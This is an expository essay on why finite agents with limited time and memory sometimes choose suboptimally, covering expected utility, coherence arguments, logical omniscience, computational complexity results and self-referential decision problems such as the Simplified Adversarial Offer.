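# Why finite agents sometimes decide suboptimally, and what this means for ideal decision theory

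## What ideal decision theory asks of an agent

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm, animal or computer program, should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. In its standard form, the theory describes an ideal agent, which has no limits on reasoning, holds beliefs that obey the rules of probability, and always picks an option of highest expected utility. Real agents are finite, with limited memory and limited time for each decision. They sometimes choose worse than an ideal agent with the same evidence and goals would. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about what this implies for the agents and for the theory.

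### Expected utility

The ideal agent's credences are its degrees of belief, each between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Its utilities are numbers that measure how much it values each possible outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by that outcome's probability. An agent that works from its own beliefs uses its credences as the probabilities.

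The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella. Her credence that it will rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5 to her, staying dry without one is worth 10, and getting wet is worth 0.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
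| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Leaving the umbrella scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, the walker would still rank the three outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella would score 4.4 against 4 for taking it. Leaving it is a gamble with a 0.4 chance of the best outcome and a 0.6 chance of the worst. For the gamble to be as good as carrying the umbrella, she would need a 0.5 chance of the best outcome under the first set of utilities, but only a one-third chance under the second. Utilities therefore represent how much risk an agent would take to get one outcome rather than another. The preferences they represent need not be selfish, since a person can assign more utility to a gift to charity than to a lavish dinner.

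### The axioms and the theorem

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known argument that a rational agent's choices should fit a sum of products. They started from preferences alone. Their agent compares prospects, which are lists of outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out three axioms for these preferences.

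Ordering requires that the agent can compare any two prospects, either preferring one or being indifferent. It also requires that if the agent ranks P at least as high as Q, and Q at least as high as R, then it ranks P at least as high as R. Continuity requires that if Q is worse than P but better than R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q, as the walker's even gamble was exactly as good as carrying the umbrella. This rules out outcomes that are infinitely better than others. Independence requires that whatever two gambles have in common makes no difference to which one the agent prefers. If the agent prefers P to Q, it also prefers a 30 per cent chance of P to a 30 per cent chance of Q when the other 70 per cent brings the same thing in both cases.

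The theorem is that any agent whose preferences satisfy all three axioms has a utility function *u* on outcomes such that it finds P at least as good as Q exactly when V(P) ≥ V(Q), where

V(P) = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ)

and pᵢ is the probability that P gives to outcome xᵢ. So the agent's preferences look as if it maximised expected utility, whatever goes on inside it. The probabilities in this version come ready-made with the prospects. Leonard Savage, a statistician who built on earlier work by Frank Ramsey, used a richer set of axioms to derive the agent's credences from its preferences too.

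None of this proves that a rational agent must satisfy the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the requirement that an agent be able to compare any two options as a mathematical convenience more than a principle of rationality. Independence is the most disputed axiom, according to the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, and the standard case against it comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In his example, people first choose between a sure $1 million and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most take the sure million. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and most choose the chance of $5 million. The second pair is the first with $1 million removed from the same 89 per cent of cases on both sides, so independence forbids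 choosing the sure million in the first pair and the chance of $5 million in the second. Somebody who sees this conflict and stands by both choices is disagreeing with the axiom, not running out of time to think.

### Why coherence is supposed to matter

An agent is coherent when its credences follow the rules of probability and its preferences satisfy the axioms. The usual arguments for coherence try to show that an incoherent agent can face a guaranteed loss.

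A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable by an agent's own credences but together guarantee the agent a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of an agent with credence 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation. The agent pays 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false, so it spends $1.02 to collect exactly $1.

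A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent with less than it started with, even though each trade is acceptable by the agent's own preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson imagines a new professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. The dean charges $20 for each swap, first from A to C, then from C to B, and then from B back to A. The professor ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

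A professor who saw the whole scheme coming would take the first swap and refuse the next. Gustafsson grants this and rearranges the offers. The exploiter first offers to let the agent keep A for a small fee. If the agent refuses, he offers B in exchange for A, and if the agent refuses again, he offers C. An agent with foresight knows that it would accept C at the end, since it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A minus the fee and B, and the agent prefers A as long as the fee is small. Because it looks ahead, the agent pays to keep A when it could have kept it for free. Gustafsson thinks arguments of this kind succeed for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only something that is almost a money pump.

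### Logical omniscience

The probability rules require an agent's credences to respect logical consequence. If a conclusion follows from two beliefs, and the agent has credence 0.9 in each, its credence in the conclusion must be at least 0.8, because the chance that at least one belief is false is at most 0.1 + 0.1. This holds whether the derivation takes one line or a million, so an agent that always obeys the requirement is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it believes.

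The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Bounded Rationality*, gives an example of how far real people fall short of this. He offers you £100 if you can name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. You want the money, and you are physically able to say "181 and 457". This answer follows from simple facts of arithmetic that you don't doubt, so by the probability rules you should already be confident that it is right. An agent that maximised expected utility would give the answer, but you would almost certainly say nothing or guess.

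Chess is a larger example of the same point. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo proved that either White can force a win, or Black can, or each can force a draw. Two ideal agents who cared only about winning would know which of these is true, so Schwarz observes that they would agree to a draw or one of them would resign before the first move. The ideal also requires perfect memory. An agent that updates its credences in the standard way never loses a certainty, so it would still know what it ate on every day of its life. In *Bounded Rationality*, the computer scientist Doyle (1997) sums up the requirement as a complete and consistent preference order and probability measure over all possible contingencies.

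Savage saw the difficulty in his own theory. In a 1967 draft quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that "some departures from theory are inevitable, and some even laudable". For example, a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize was worth. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, and suspected, but couldn't prove, that any attempt would end in paradox. The problem arises when we apply the theory to an agent whose reasoning uses time or other resources, which an ideal agent's does not.

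Coherence arguments are also weaker here than elsewhere. Suppose you have credence 0.01 that 181 and 457 are the factors of 82,717. You would sell a bet that pays £1 if they are for two pence, and you would be certain to lose, but a bookmaker could plan this only after doing the multiplication. Gustafsson requires that the exploiter use no knowledge that the agent lacks access to, because losing to somebody better informed is no sign of irrationality. The formal theory doesn't settle whether you lack access to the result of a multiplication you had no time to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one response that keeps logical omniscience as the norm and measures how far an agent's credences fall short of it.

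### A standard for choices, not a method of choosing

The principle of maximising expected utility specifies which act an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires. It puts no condition on how the agent arrives at the act, so it does not require the agent to calculate expected utilities. *Decision Theory* likewise describes expected utility as a means of assessing the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure itself.

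Under ideal decision theory, calculating expected utilities is often worse than acting at once. Schwarz describes an agent that can turn left, turn right, or sit down, work out which turn has the higher expected utility, and then take it. The calculation takes time and effort. Turning the better way immediately gets the same result without the delay or effort, so it has the higher expected utility.

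We still need to explain how anyone could reliably pick the best act without calculating. A contestant who blurts out "181 and 457" at random satisfies the principle on that occasion, but guessing is not a sensible way to decide. Part of Schwarz's answer is that following a rule that takes little computation often leads to the best act. He borrows an example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in which a fielder catches a ball without computing its path. If she moves so that the angle between her and the ball stays within a certain range, she will end up where it comes down. Habits and plans can work in a similar way. Once you have decided to go to the shop, carrying on is usually best, so you need not reconsider unless you learn something surprising. Schwarz concludes that many of the strategies people describe as alternatives to maximising expected utility may be efficient ways of doing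 it.

This is a good defence against the charge that the theory is absurd, but it doesn't cover every case. The fielder has a rule that works, but nobody has a comparable shortcut for factoring 82,717 in ten seconds. Many decision problems are also intractable, meaning that a solution exists but the time or memory needed to find it grows too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. In these cases, a finite agent will miss the best act whatever method it uses.

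### Three meanings of "suboptimal"

People call a decision suboptimal for different reasons. One is that it turned out badly, which can happen through bad luck even when the decision was not at fault. The walker who takes her umbrella will carry it for nothing four times in ten, and so will an ideal agent with the same credences.

Others call a decision suboptimal when a different option had higher expected utility, judged on the agent's own evidence and all the logical consequences of that evidence. From here on, "suboptimal" has only this meaning. Your silence about 82,717 was suboptimal in this sense. An ideal agent never decides suboptimally, even if its decisions turn out badly.

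A third complaint is that the decision was worse than the one the best program for the agent's hardware would have made. Bounded optimality is based on this comparison. It requires an agent to run the program that performs best in a given environment, out of all the programs its hardware can run.

A decision can be suboptimal without being open to this last complaint. Suppose that, in a variant of Schwarz's offer, a contestant faces a long series of numbers, each the product of two three-digit primes, and has ten seconds for each. The right factors earn £100, a wrong answer earns nothing, and skipping the number earns £5. Suppose also that no method a human brain can run finds the factors of more than a few such numbers in the time, and that a blind guess almost never wins. Then the best program for a human brain works for nine seconds and skips the number if it has no answer. It skips 82,717.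 Counting pounds as utility, skipping is worth £5, while the available answer "181 and 457" is worth £100, so the decision is suboptimal by £95. But no other program the contestant could run would earn more over the whole series.

The long run is essential to the example. If 82,717 were the only number the contestant would ever see, the best program would simply store "181 and 457" and say it. "The best program" has no meaning until somebody specifies the range of problems the program has to handle, and the choice of range can matter a good deal.

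### Simon's proposal

The idea of building an agent's limits into the definition of rational choice goes back to the social scientist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He saw no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity do, or even can, perform the computations that the classical theory describes. He proposed replacing it with a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. His agent searches for an option that is good enough and then takes it, which is now called satisficing. To show how much work this saves, he tried it on two chess positions. Sixteen further moves allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but he had to examine fewer than 100 because he was looking for a good move instead of the best one. In that paper he wrote of "limited" rationality. The term "bounded rationality" came two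 years later in his book *Models of Man*, as Daston notes in *Simon and the Sirens* (2015). His entry for an economics dictionary, *Rationality, bounded*, defines it as rational choice that takes into account the decision-maker's limits of knowledge and computational capacity. Simon still saw a use for the more complete models. He distinguished the question of how an organism should behave given its limits from the question of how it could gain the capacity to do better by the standard of a fuller model.

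## Why limited time and memory lead to some suboptimal decisions

There is a simple argument that finite agents will sometimes decide suboptimally.

1. A finite agent has limited memory and limited time for each decision.
2. Some decision problems have a best option that the agent cannot reliably find within those limits.
3. The agent meets some of these problems.
4. Therefore, the agent will sometimes choose suboptimally.

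A program can always store the answer to a single problem, such as the factors of 82,717, so "reliably" in premise 2 refers to a range of problems. The premise holds when every program that the agent's hardware can run in the available time gets some problems in the range wrong.

An agent that can't find the best option may still guess it, so the conclusion is about the long run. Guessing gives the agent an even chance of answering one yes-or-no question correctly, but only about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of answering all of a hundred correctly. Even an agent that errs on only one problem in a hundred has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting 500 in a row right, if its errors are independent.

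Few people dispute premise 1. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and a later estimate of four. Notebooks and computers extend memory without making it unlimited. Time is limited partly because circumstances change while an agent deliberates. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define a perfectly rational agent as one that maximises expected utility at every instant. They conclude that no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because computing a choice takes time. A chess program that is certain to find the right move eventually may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Premises 2 and 3 need more defence.

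### What fits in memory

In *Bounded Rationality*, Schwarz imagines designing a robot that has credences and utilities for 50 logically independent propositions, which he considers an absurdly small number. The robot needs a credence for every combination in which each of the 50 is true or false, because its credence in "it is warm and the window is open" doesn't follow from its credences in the two halves. There are 2⁵⁰ of these combinations, or 1,125,899,906,842,624, and the robot needs a utility for each of them too.

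At eight bytes per number, the credences alone take up about 9 petabytes. A large data centre could hold that, but each further proposition doubles the size of the table, and a table for 100 propositions would be about 10¹⁵ times as large. A brain would run out of space sooner. *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (Cherniak 1988) estimates that the human cerebral cortex has about 5 × 10¹³ synapses. If each synapse stored one bit and the cortex stored nothing else, it would have room for one bit for each combination of truth values of 45 propositions, but not of 46. The estimate is rough, but even ten times as many synapses would raise the limit only to 48 propositions.

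The robot's designer can shrink the table by making assumptions. If the robot cares about only 20 of the 50 propositions, it needs 2²⁰ utilities, or about a million. If the designer also assumes that the value of a combination is the sum of the values of its parts, the robot needs only 40. But then it can't represent that a battery and a cable are valuable only together.

The most drastic assumption about credences is that all 50 propositions are independent, so the probability of any combination is the product of the individual probabilities. This cuts the table to 50 numbers, but it can make the robot choose badly. Suppose the robot sells ice cream, and its past observations support a probability of 0.5 that the day is warm. On warm days, a certain window is open with probability 0.8, and there are people on the street with probability 0.8. On cold days, both probabilities are 0.2. Within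 each kind of day, whether the window is open is independent of whether there are people on the street. The robot sees that the window is open. Going out costs 6 and earns 10 if there are people to sell to.

An open window suggests warm weather, which suggests people. The probability of people given an open window is

(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.68,

so going out has an expected utility of 10 × 0.68 − 6 = 0.8, and the robot should go. If it treats the propositions as independent, the window is irrelevant and the probability of people stays at 0.5. Going out then seems to have an expected utility of −1, and the robot stays in.

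The robot can avoid this mistake by assuming only that, once it knows whether it is warm, the window gives it no further information about people. Schwarz uses this conditional independence to reduce the numbers needed for the three propositions from seven to five: the probability of warm weather, and the probabilities of an open window and of people for each kind of weather. The reduction grows quickly with more propositions. A Bayesian network is a diagram that links each proposition to the ones it directly depends on. If each of the 50 propositions depends directly on at most three others, the robot needs at most 50 × 2³ = 400 numbers. But if people go out and residents open their windows on festival days whatever the weather, an open window is evidence of people even on warm days, and the five numbers can't represent that.

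The robot also needs a simplifying assumption for histories. If its surroundings can be in any of 100 states, there are 10²⁰ possible histories of ten states. If the robot assumes that each state depends only on the one before it (the Markov assumption), it needs 100 probabilities for the first state and 10,000 for each of the nine later steps, or 90,100 in total. (Schwarz gives 990,100, which is the figure for histories of 100 states.) The assumption fails when older events matter, as when the wait for a charging station depends on how long the current user has been there. The robot can include that time in its description of the present state, but then it has more states to keep track of.

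All these savings depend on structure in the robot's environment, and without it no encoding can help. Suppose somebody reads the robot a random string of a million bits and later offers it a prize for repeating the string exactly. If the robot has only 999,990 bits of memory, it can be in at most 2⁹⁹⁹˒⁹⁹⁰ different states when asked to answer, so it can give at most that many different answers. Whatever program it runs, it will be right for at most one string in 1,024, whereas an ideal agent, which forgets nothing, would always be right.

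You could object that a forgotten string is no longer part of the robot's evidence, so a wrong guess is not suboptimal. The objection has some force, because the standard for suboptimal decisions refers to the agent's own evidence without specifying whether that includes evidence the agent has lost. Limits on time don't raise this doubt, because an agent can run out of time while it still has all its evidence.

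### What fits in the available time

Suppose an agent wants to know whether its beliefs could all be true together. The simplest method is a truth table, which has a row for each way the basic propositions could be true or false. The beliefs are consistent if at least one row makes them all true. For *n* logically independent propositions, the table has 2ⁿ rows.

Cherniak imagines a computer that checks each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. In 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe, it would check fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ rows. A table for 138 propositions has more than 3 × 10⁴¹. With today's estimate of about 13.8 billion years, the computer could handle one fewer proposition.

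A truth table for 140 propositions has 2¹⁴⁰ rows, or about 1.4 × 10⁴². A computer that checked 10¹⁸ rows a second would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ years to check them all. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more propositions in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Cherniak's example with 140 beliefs, but wrongly describes the 1.4 × 10⁴² truth-table rows as pairs of beliefs. There are only 9,730 pairs, which a laptop could compare in an instant. Comparing pairs also wouldn't show whether all the beliefs are consistent. For example, any two of "Ann or Bob is at home", "Ann is out" and "Bob is out" can be true together, but all three can't.

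Beliefs about statements that use "all" and "some" are even harder to get right. Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises in first-order logic. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) gives a related proof that no program can compute a logically omniscient agent's credences in such statements, however fast the computer is or however long it runs. The agent would have credence 1 in every valid statement and credence 0 in every contradiction, so a program that computed its credences would do what Church showed to be impossible.

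However, Cherniak's figures show only that truth tables are too slow for checking whether the 140 propositions are consistent. Premise 2 requires every method to fail, and there are much better methods.

### Why both limits matter

Limited storage alone doesn't stop an agent from finding the best option, because a short program can carry out a very long search. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, retells an example from Kurt Gödel's 1956 letter to von Neumann. To find out whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols, a computer can go through all 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits and check whether any encodes a valid proof. This takes little memory, since the computer can erase each string before writing the next. But for *n* = 1,000, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the search ends.

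Limited time alone doesn't prevent an agent from deciding optimally either, if its memory is large enough. The agent could store a table of the best option for every problem it might face, and look up the answer. For chess, the table would cover more than 10⁴⁰ positions.

A finite agent does not have enough time for the search or enough memory for the table. To succeed over a wide range of problems, it needs a method that is short enough to store and fast enough to use, such as the fielder's rule for catching a ball. Computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, can help us work out when such methods exist.

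### What complexity theory has proved

Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*². They call it inefficient if the time grows exponentially, as 2ⁿ does. Aaronson illustrates this with arithmetic. The method children learn for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps. The fastest known method for factoring an *n*-digit number into primes takes roughly 2^(∛*n*) steps, which counts as inefficient.

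P is the class of problems that an efficient method can solve. NP is the class of problems for which an efficient method can check a proposed solution, even if finding one is hard. For example, a completed Sudoku is easy to check. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody has proved that the two classes differ. Aaronson reports that essentially all complexity theorists work on the assumption that they do.

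A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that checking truth-functional consistency is NP-hard. If P differs from NP, no efficient replacement for Cherniak's truth table works in every case.

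Similar results hold for the robot's Bayesian network. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard. The robot may therefore have enough memory to store the network's 400 numbers but not enough time to work out what they imply about whether there are people on the street.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation doesn't remove the difficulty. Unless P equals NP, no efficient method can estimate the probability of a proposition given some evidence to within a fixed error smaller than 0.5 in every network. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5. Under a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, they proved the same result for methods that use random sampling.

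Planning can be harder than inference. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that an agent that always observes the full state of its environment can plan efficiently, given a table of the possible states and the effects of its actions. If the agent observes only part of the state, planning over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem. PSPACE contains all of NP, so this kind of planning could be intractable even if P equals NP, though nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE.

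Other results don't depend on unproved assumptions. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can always solve more problems if given sufficiently more running time. The proof describes a program that simulates each faster program on that program's own code and then gives the opposite answer, so no faster program can agree with it in every case. Therefore, some problems solvable in exponential time have no efficient solution.

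Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that no efficient method can play perfect chess on boards generalised to *n* × *n* squares, even if P equals NP. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon later proved a stronger result about planning under partial observation with no limit on the number of steps. No algorithm, however slow, can always determine whether any plan's probability of success exceeds a given threshold. This result depends on the agent caring about success however late it comes. If the agent discounts rewards by a constant factor for each step of delay, it can ignore the distant future and still compute a plan as close to the best as it likes.

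### From hard calculations to bad choices

Most of these theorems are about calculations, but the principle of maximising expected utility doesn't require an agent to calculate anything. Perhaps an agent could have a habit or instinct that picks the best option even when the probabilities are intractable to compute.

An agent with limited time and memory could always choose correctly and quickly in some kinds of decision, but not in decisions about bets. Suppose it could, and that it valued money in proportion to the amount. We could offer it a choice between 50p and a bet that pays £1 if some proposition is true. If it takes the bet, the probability of the proposition on its evidence is at least 0.5, and we next offer 75p instead of 50p. If it takes the 50p, we next offer 25p. Each choice halves the range in which the probability can lie, so 20 choices fix it to within one in a million.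 The agent would therefore give us an efficient method of inference, and Dagum and Luby proved that there is none unless P equals NP. This holds whether the agent calculates, follows a habit or acts on an inherited instinct, because all of these are programs that run on its hardware.

These mistakes can be small. When the probability is 0.501, an agent that takes 50p instead of the bet loses only a tenth of a penny in expected value. Suppose we require only that the agent never lose more than 10p of expected value on such a choice, and then offer it 0p, 10p, 20p and so on up to £1 as alternatives to the same bet. If it prefers the bet to 30p but prefers 40p to the bet, the probability must be between 0.2 and 0.5, so an estimate of 0.35 is wrong by at most 0.15. Dagum and Luby's theorem implies that, if P differs from NP, no efficient program can guarantee even this level of accuracy in general,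 so any efficient program for making these choices will lose more than 10p on some of them.

Approximation works in many cases. To estimate how likely a proposition is given its evidence, an agent can simulate the network many times, throw away the runs that don't match the evidence, and see how often the proposition is true in the rest. A few thousand runs are enough if the evidence was fairly likely to begin with. But if the evidence consists of 100 independent details, each with a probability of 1/2, only about one run in 10³⁰ will match.

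An agent can also save time by limiting how far it reasons. Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018), in *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning*, studied agents that reason only to a certain depth. They found that reasoning is tractable if the depth is constant, but PSPACE-complete if the depth is part of the input and can grow from case to case. An agent that fixes its depth in advance can therefore keep its reasoning tractable, but it will miss any consequence that lies deeper.

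A good approximation makes mistakes smaller without making the choice optimal. A delivery driver whose route is 1 per cent longer than the shortest one has still chosen suboptimally. The four-step argument doesn't imply that the losses are large.

### One machine and problems of a fixed size

Another weakness of the theorems about efficiency is that they describe how running time grows as problems get larger, while a real agent faces problems of limited size. Aaronson points out that a method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps counts as inefficient and one that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient, although the first would be much faster in practice. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's theorem about chess on boards of every size has no implications for the ordinary board of 64 squares, so it does not rule out a short, fast program that plays ordinary chess perfectly.

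Some results do apply to machines and problems of a fixed size. In 1949 Claude Shannon showed by counting that almost all functions of *n* yes-or-no inputs need enormous circuits. Think of each input as a fact about the agent's situation and the output as its choice between two options. There are 2ⁿ possible situations, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ ways of assigning a best option to each. A circuit consists of gates, and each gate combines two signals in one of 16 ways. Each signal comes from one of the *n* inputs or from one of the circuit's *s* gates, so there are at most

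(16 × (*n* + *s*)²)ˢ

circuits with *s* gates. Take 100 inputs and 10²⁰ gates. The formula gives about 2 to the power 1.4 × 10²² circuits, but there are about 2 to the power 1.3 × 10³⁰ functions. Almost none of the functions has a circuit of that size.

This proves premise 2 for one range of problems without any assumption about P and NP. But nearly all the functions in Shannon's count are lists of answers with no pattern. An agent facing one would have to know the whole list before its evidence could settle which option was best, and no finite agent could store the list. The problems that matter more for the argument have a short description and are still too hard.

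Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer studied a simple formal language for making statements about whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers. An algorithm can decide whether any given statement in the language is true. But Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that a circuit that does this for all statements of up to 610 symbols needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If we offered an ideal agent £1 for saying correctly whether one of these statements is true, it would always win the pound. Any computer that could physically exist would get some of the statements wrong or fail to answer.

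### How often hard problems come up

Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that hard statements exist, but an agent might never encounter one. Premise 3 is therefore a separate claim, and it is false for some agents. For example, noughts and crosses has fewer than 6,000 positions, so a program that only plays this game can store the best move for each position and never make a mistake.

Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, warns against moving too quickly from theorems about hard problems to conclusions about real reasoning. Gilbert Harman had argued that people should not revise their beliefs by updating probabilities, because with *n* beliefs this could take 2ⁿ additions. Millgram replies that the general case includes a worst case that reasoners often don't face. Most of our beliefs are relevant to each other only through a few others. For example, Millgram's beliefs about the corner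 grocery store affect his beliefs about East Asian politics only because he buys his newspaper there and needs to believe that the copy is genuine. If a network of beliefs is shaped like a tree, the time it takes to update is proportional to its longest path. Millgram adds that Harman's own proposal, to revise beliefs to make them more coherent overall, is probably harder than the alternatives Harman rejects.

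Experience with computers supports Millgram. Programs now routinely check the consistency of hundreds of thousands of propositions in industrial problems, although Cherniak's imaginary computer could not finish a truth table for 138. The programs succeed because these problems have structure they can exploit.

Millgram's reply works against Harman, whose argument requires updating to be too hard in general, but the four-step argument requires only that the agent actually meets some hard cases. Millgram's reply does show that we can't infer from an NP-hardness theorem how often an agent will go wrong. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) are less optimistic about ordinary cases. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, they hold that exact Bayesian updating and optimal choice are feasible only in small or highly structured environments, and that most realistic choice problems are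 neither small nor highly structured. Even an agent with a perfectly accurate model of the world might face hard computations, such as finding the shortest route through many cities or judging whether an encryption method is secure.

Encryption gives the clearest examples of problems that are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst case. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that no efficient method can distinguish from a random one. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. But Aaronson notes that there are many plausible candidates and that modern cryptography relies on the belief that at least some of them work.

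Suppose an agent knows the generator's program and has seen the first 1,000 bits it produced from a 256-bit seed. The agent can now bet at even odds on each bit that follows. Almost certainly only one seed fits the bits it has seen, so its evidence already determines the later ones, and an ideal agent would win every bet. A finite agent would have to search through as many as 2²⁵⁶ seeds, or about 10⁷⁷. If the generator is as good as cryptographers hope, no faster method would do noticeably better than chance. With nearly every seed, then, a finite agent will miss bets that an ideal agent would win from the same evidence, whether it guesses or declines to bet.

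People who encrypt their messages deliberately give any eavesdropper who would benefit from reading them a problem that is hard to solve with limited time and memory. Hard cases also become more common when an opponent can choose the problems. A chess player who knows that you calculate badly in crowded positions will try to create them. Your success rate in randomly chosen positions is then a poor predictor of how well you will do against that player.

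## Decision problems that depend on the agent's own choice

If an opponent sets an agent hard problems, the agent can defend itself by getting a faster computer. Speed doesn't help when the value of an option depends on the agent's own choice, because however long the agent thinks, it still ends up choosing something.

### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

In Oesterheld and colleagues' Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent chooses between options A and B. A pays 1/2 for certain. B pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on this problem, picks A, and 0 otherwise. To set this up, somebody could run a copy of the program in advance and put money in B only if the copy picked A.

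Suppose the agent is deterministic, meaning its program always picks the same option when it faces the same problem. If the agent is also logically omniscient and knows its own program, it knows what it will choose before it chooses, because its choice follows from the program and the problem.

| What the agent knows | Value of A | Value of B | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will pick A | 1/2 | 1 | B |
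| It will pick B | 1/2 | 0 | A |

In both cases, the best option is the one the agent will not pick. An agent that always picked the best option would have to do the opposite of what it knew it would do, which is a contradiction. So no deterministic, logically omniscient agent can choose optimally in either case. The proof assumes no limit on time or memory, so more of either would not help.

A finite agent avoids the contradiction because it doesn't know what it will pick until it has finished thinking. If it is deterministic, it gets 1/2 if it picks A and 0 if it picks B. It can never get 1, because B is worth 1 only if the agent doesn't pick it.

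You could object that the agent should value each option on the supposition that it picks that option, as evidential decision theory does. B pays 0 if the agent picks it, so on this view the agent should pick A. Causal decision theory, the rival view, values an act by what it would bring about, and holds fixed everything the act can't influence, such as an earlier run of the agent's program. The evidential answer seems sensible, but logical omniscience makes it hard to calculate. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that is certain of its own action gives every other action a probability of 0. If the agent is certain to pick A, the probability that B pays 1, given that the agent picks B, is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

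More reasoning can also make a decision worse. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for proofs about what it would get in each case, and takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it found a proof of the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0", it would take the $5. The statement would then be true, because the agent would get $5 and logic counts an if-then statement as true whenever its "if" part is false. The agent's own logic can therefore prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. An agent that searches for long enough will therefore find the proof and take the $5, while one that stops sooner will take the $10.

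### What randomising solves

Suppose that in the Simplified Adversarial Offer the agent picks A with probability *q*, and that the environment's run of the program draws its own random numbers. B pays 1 whenever the environment's run picks A, so B is worth *q* on average, while A is worth 1/2. The agent therefore has a reason to pick B every time if *q* is more than 1/2, and A every time if *q* is less than 1/2. Only *q* = 1/2 is stable, because both options are then worth the same.

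This removes the contradiction. The agent can know its own program, including the value of *q*, and still have no reason to change what it does. Game theorists treat rock-paper-scissors the same way. If both players choose each move with probability 1/3, neither can do better by switching, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

The stable probability is not the one that earns the most. The agent's average earnings are

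*q* × 1/2 + (1 − *q*) × *q*,

which comes to 1/2 when *q* = 1/2, no more than it would earn by always picking A. The maximum is 9/16, when *q* = 3/4. But an agent with *q* = 3/4 can work out that B is worth 3/4, so whenever it picks A it passes up something better. If it responds by always picking B, it earns nothing.

Philosophers call a choice ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent that knows it will make that choice. Picking A with probability 3/4 is not ratifiable. Some programs learn by estimating the value of each action. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a proof by Bell and colleagues that such programs cannot settle on a policy that isn't ratifiable, and may therefore miss the policy that earns the most.

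Randomising fails if the environment can predict the random draw. B is then worth nothing whenever the agent takes it, so an agent with *q* = 1/2 gets 1/4 on average, half of what it would get by always picking A. An omniscient agent that knew the draw in advance would face the original contradiction.

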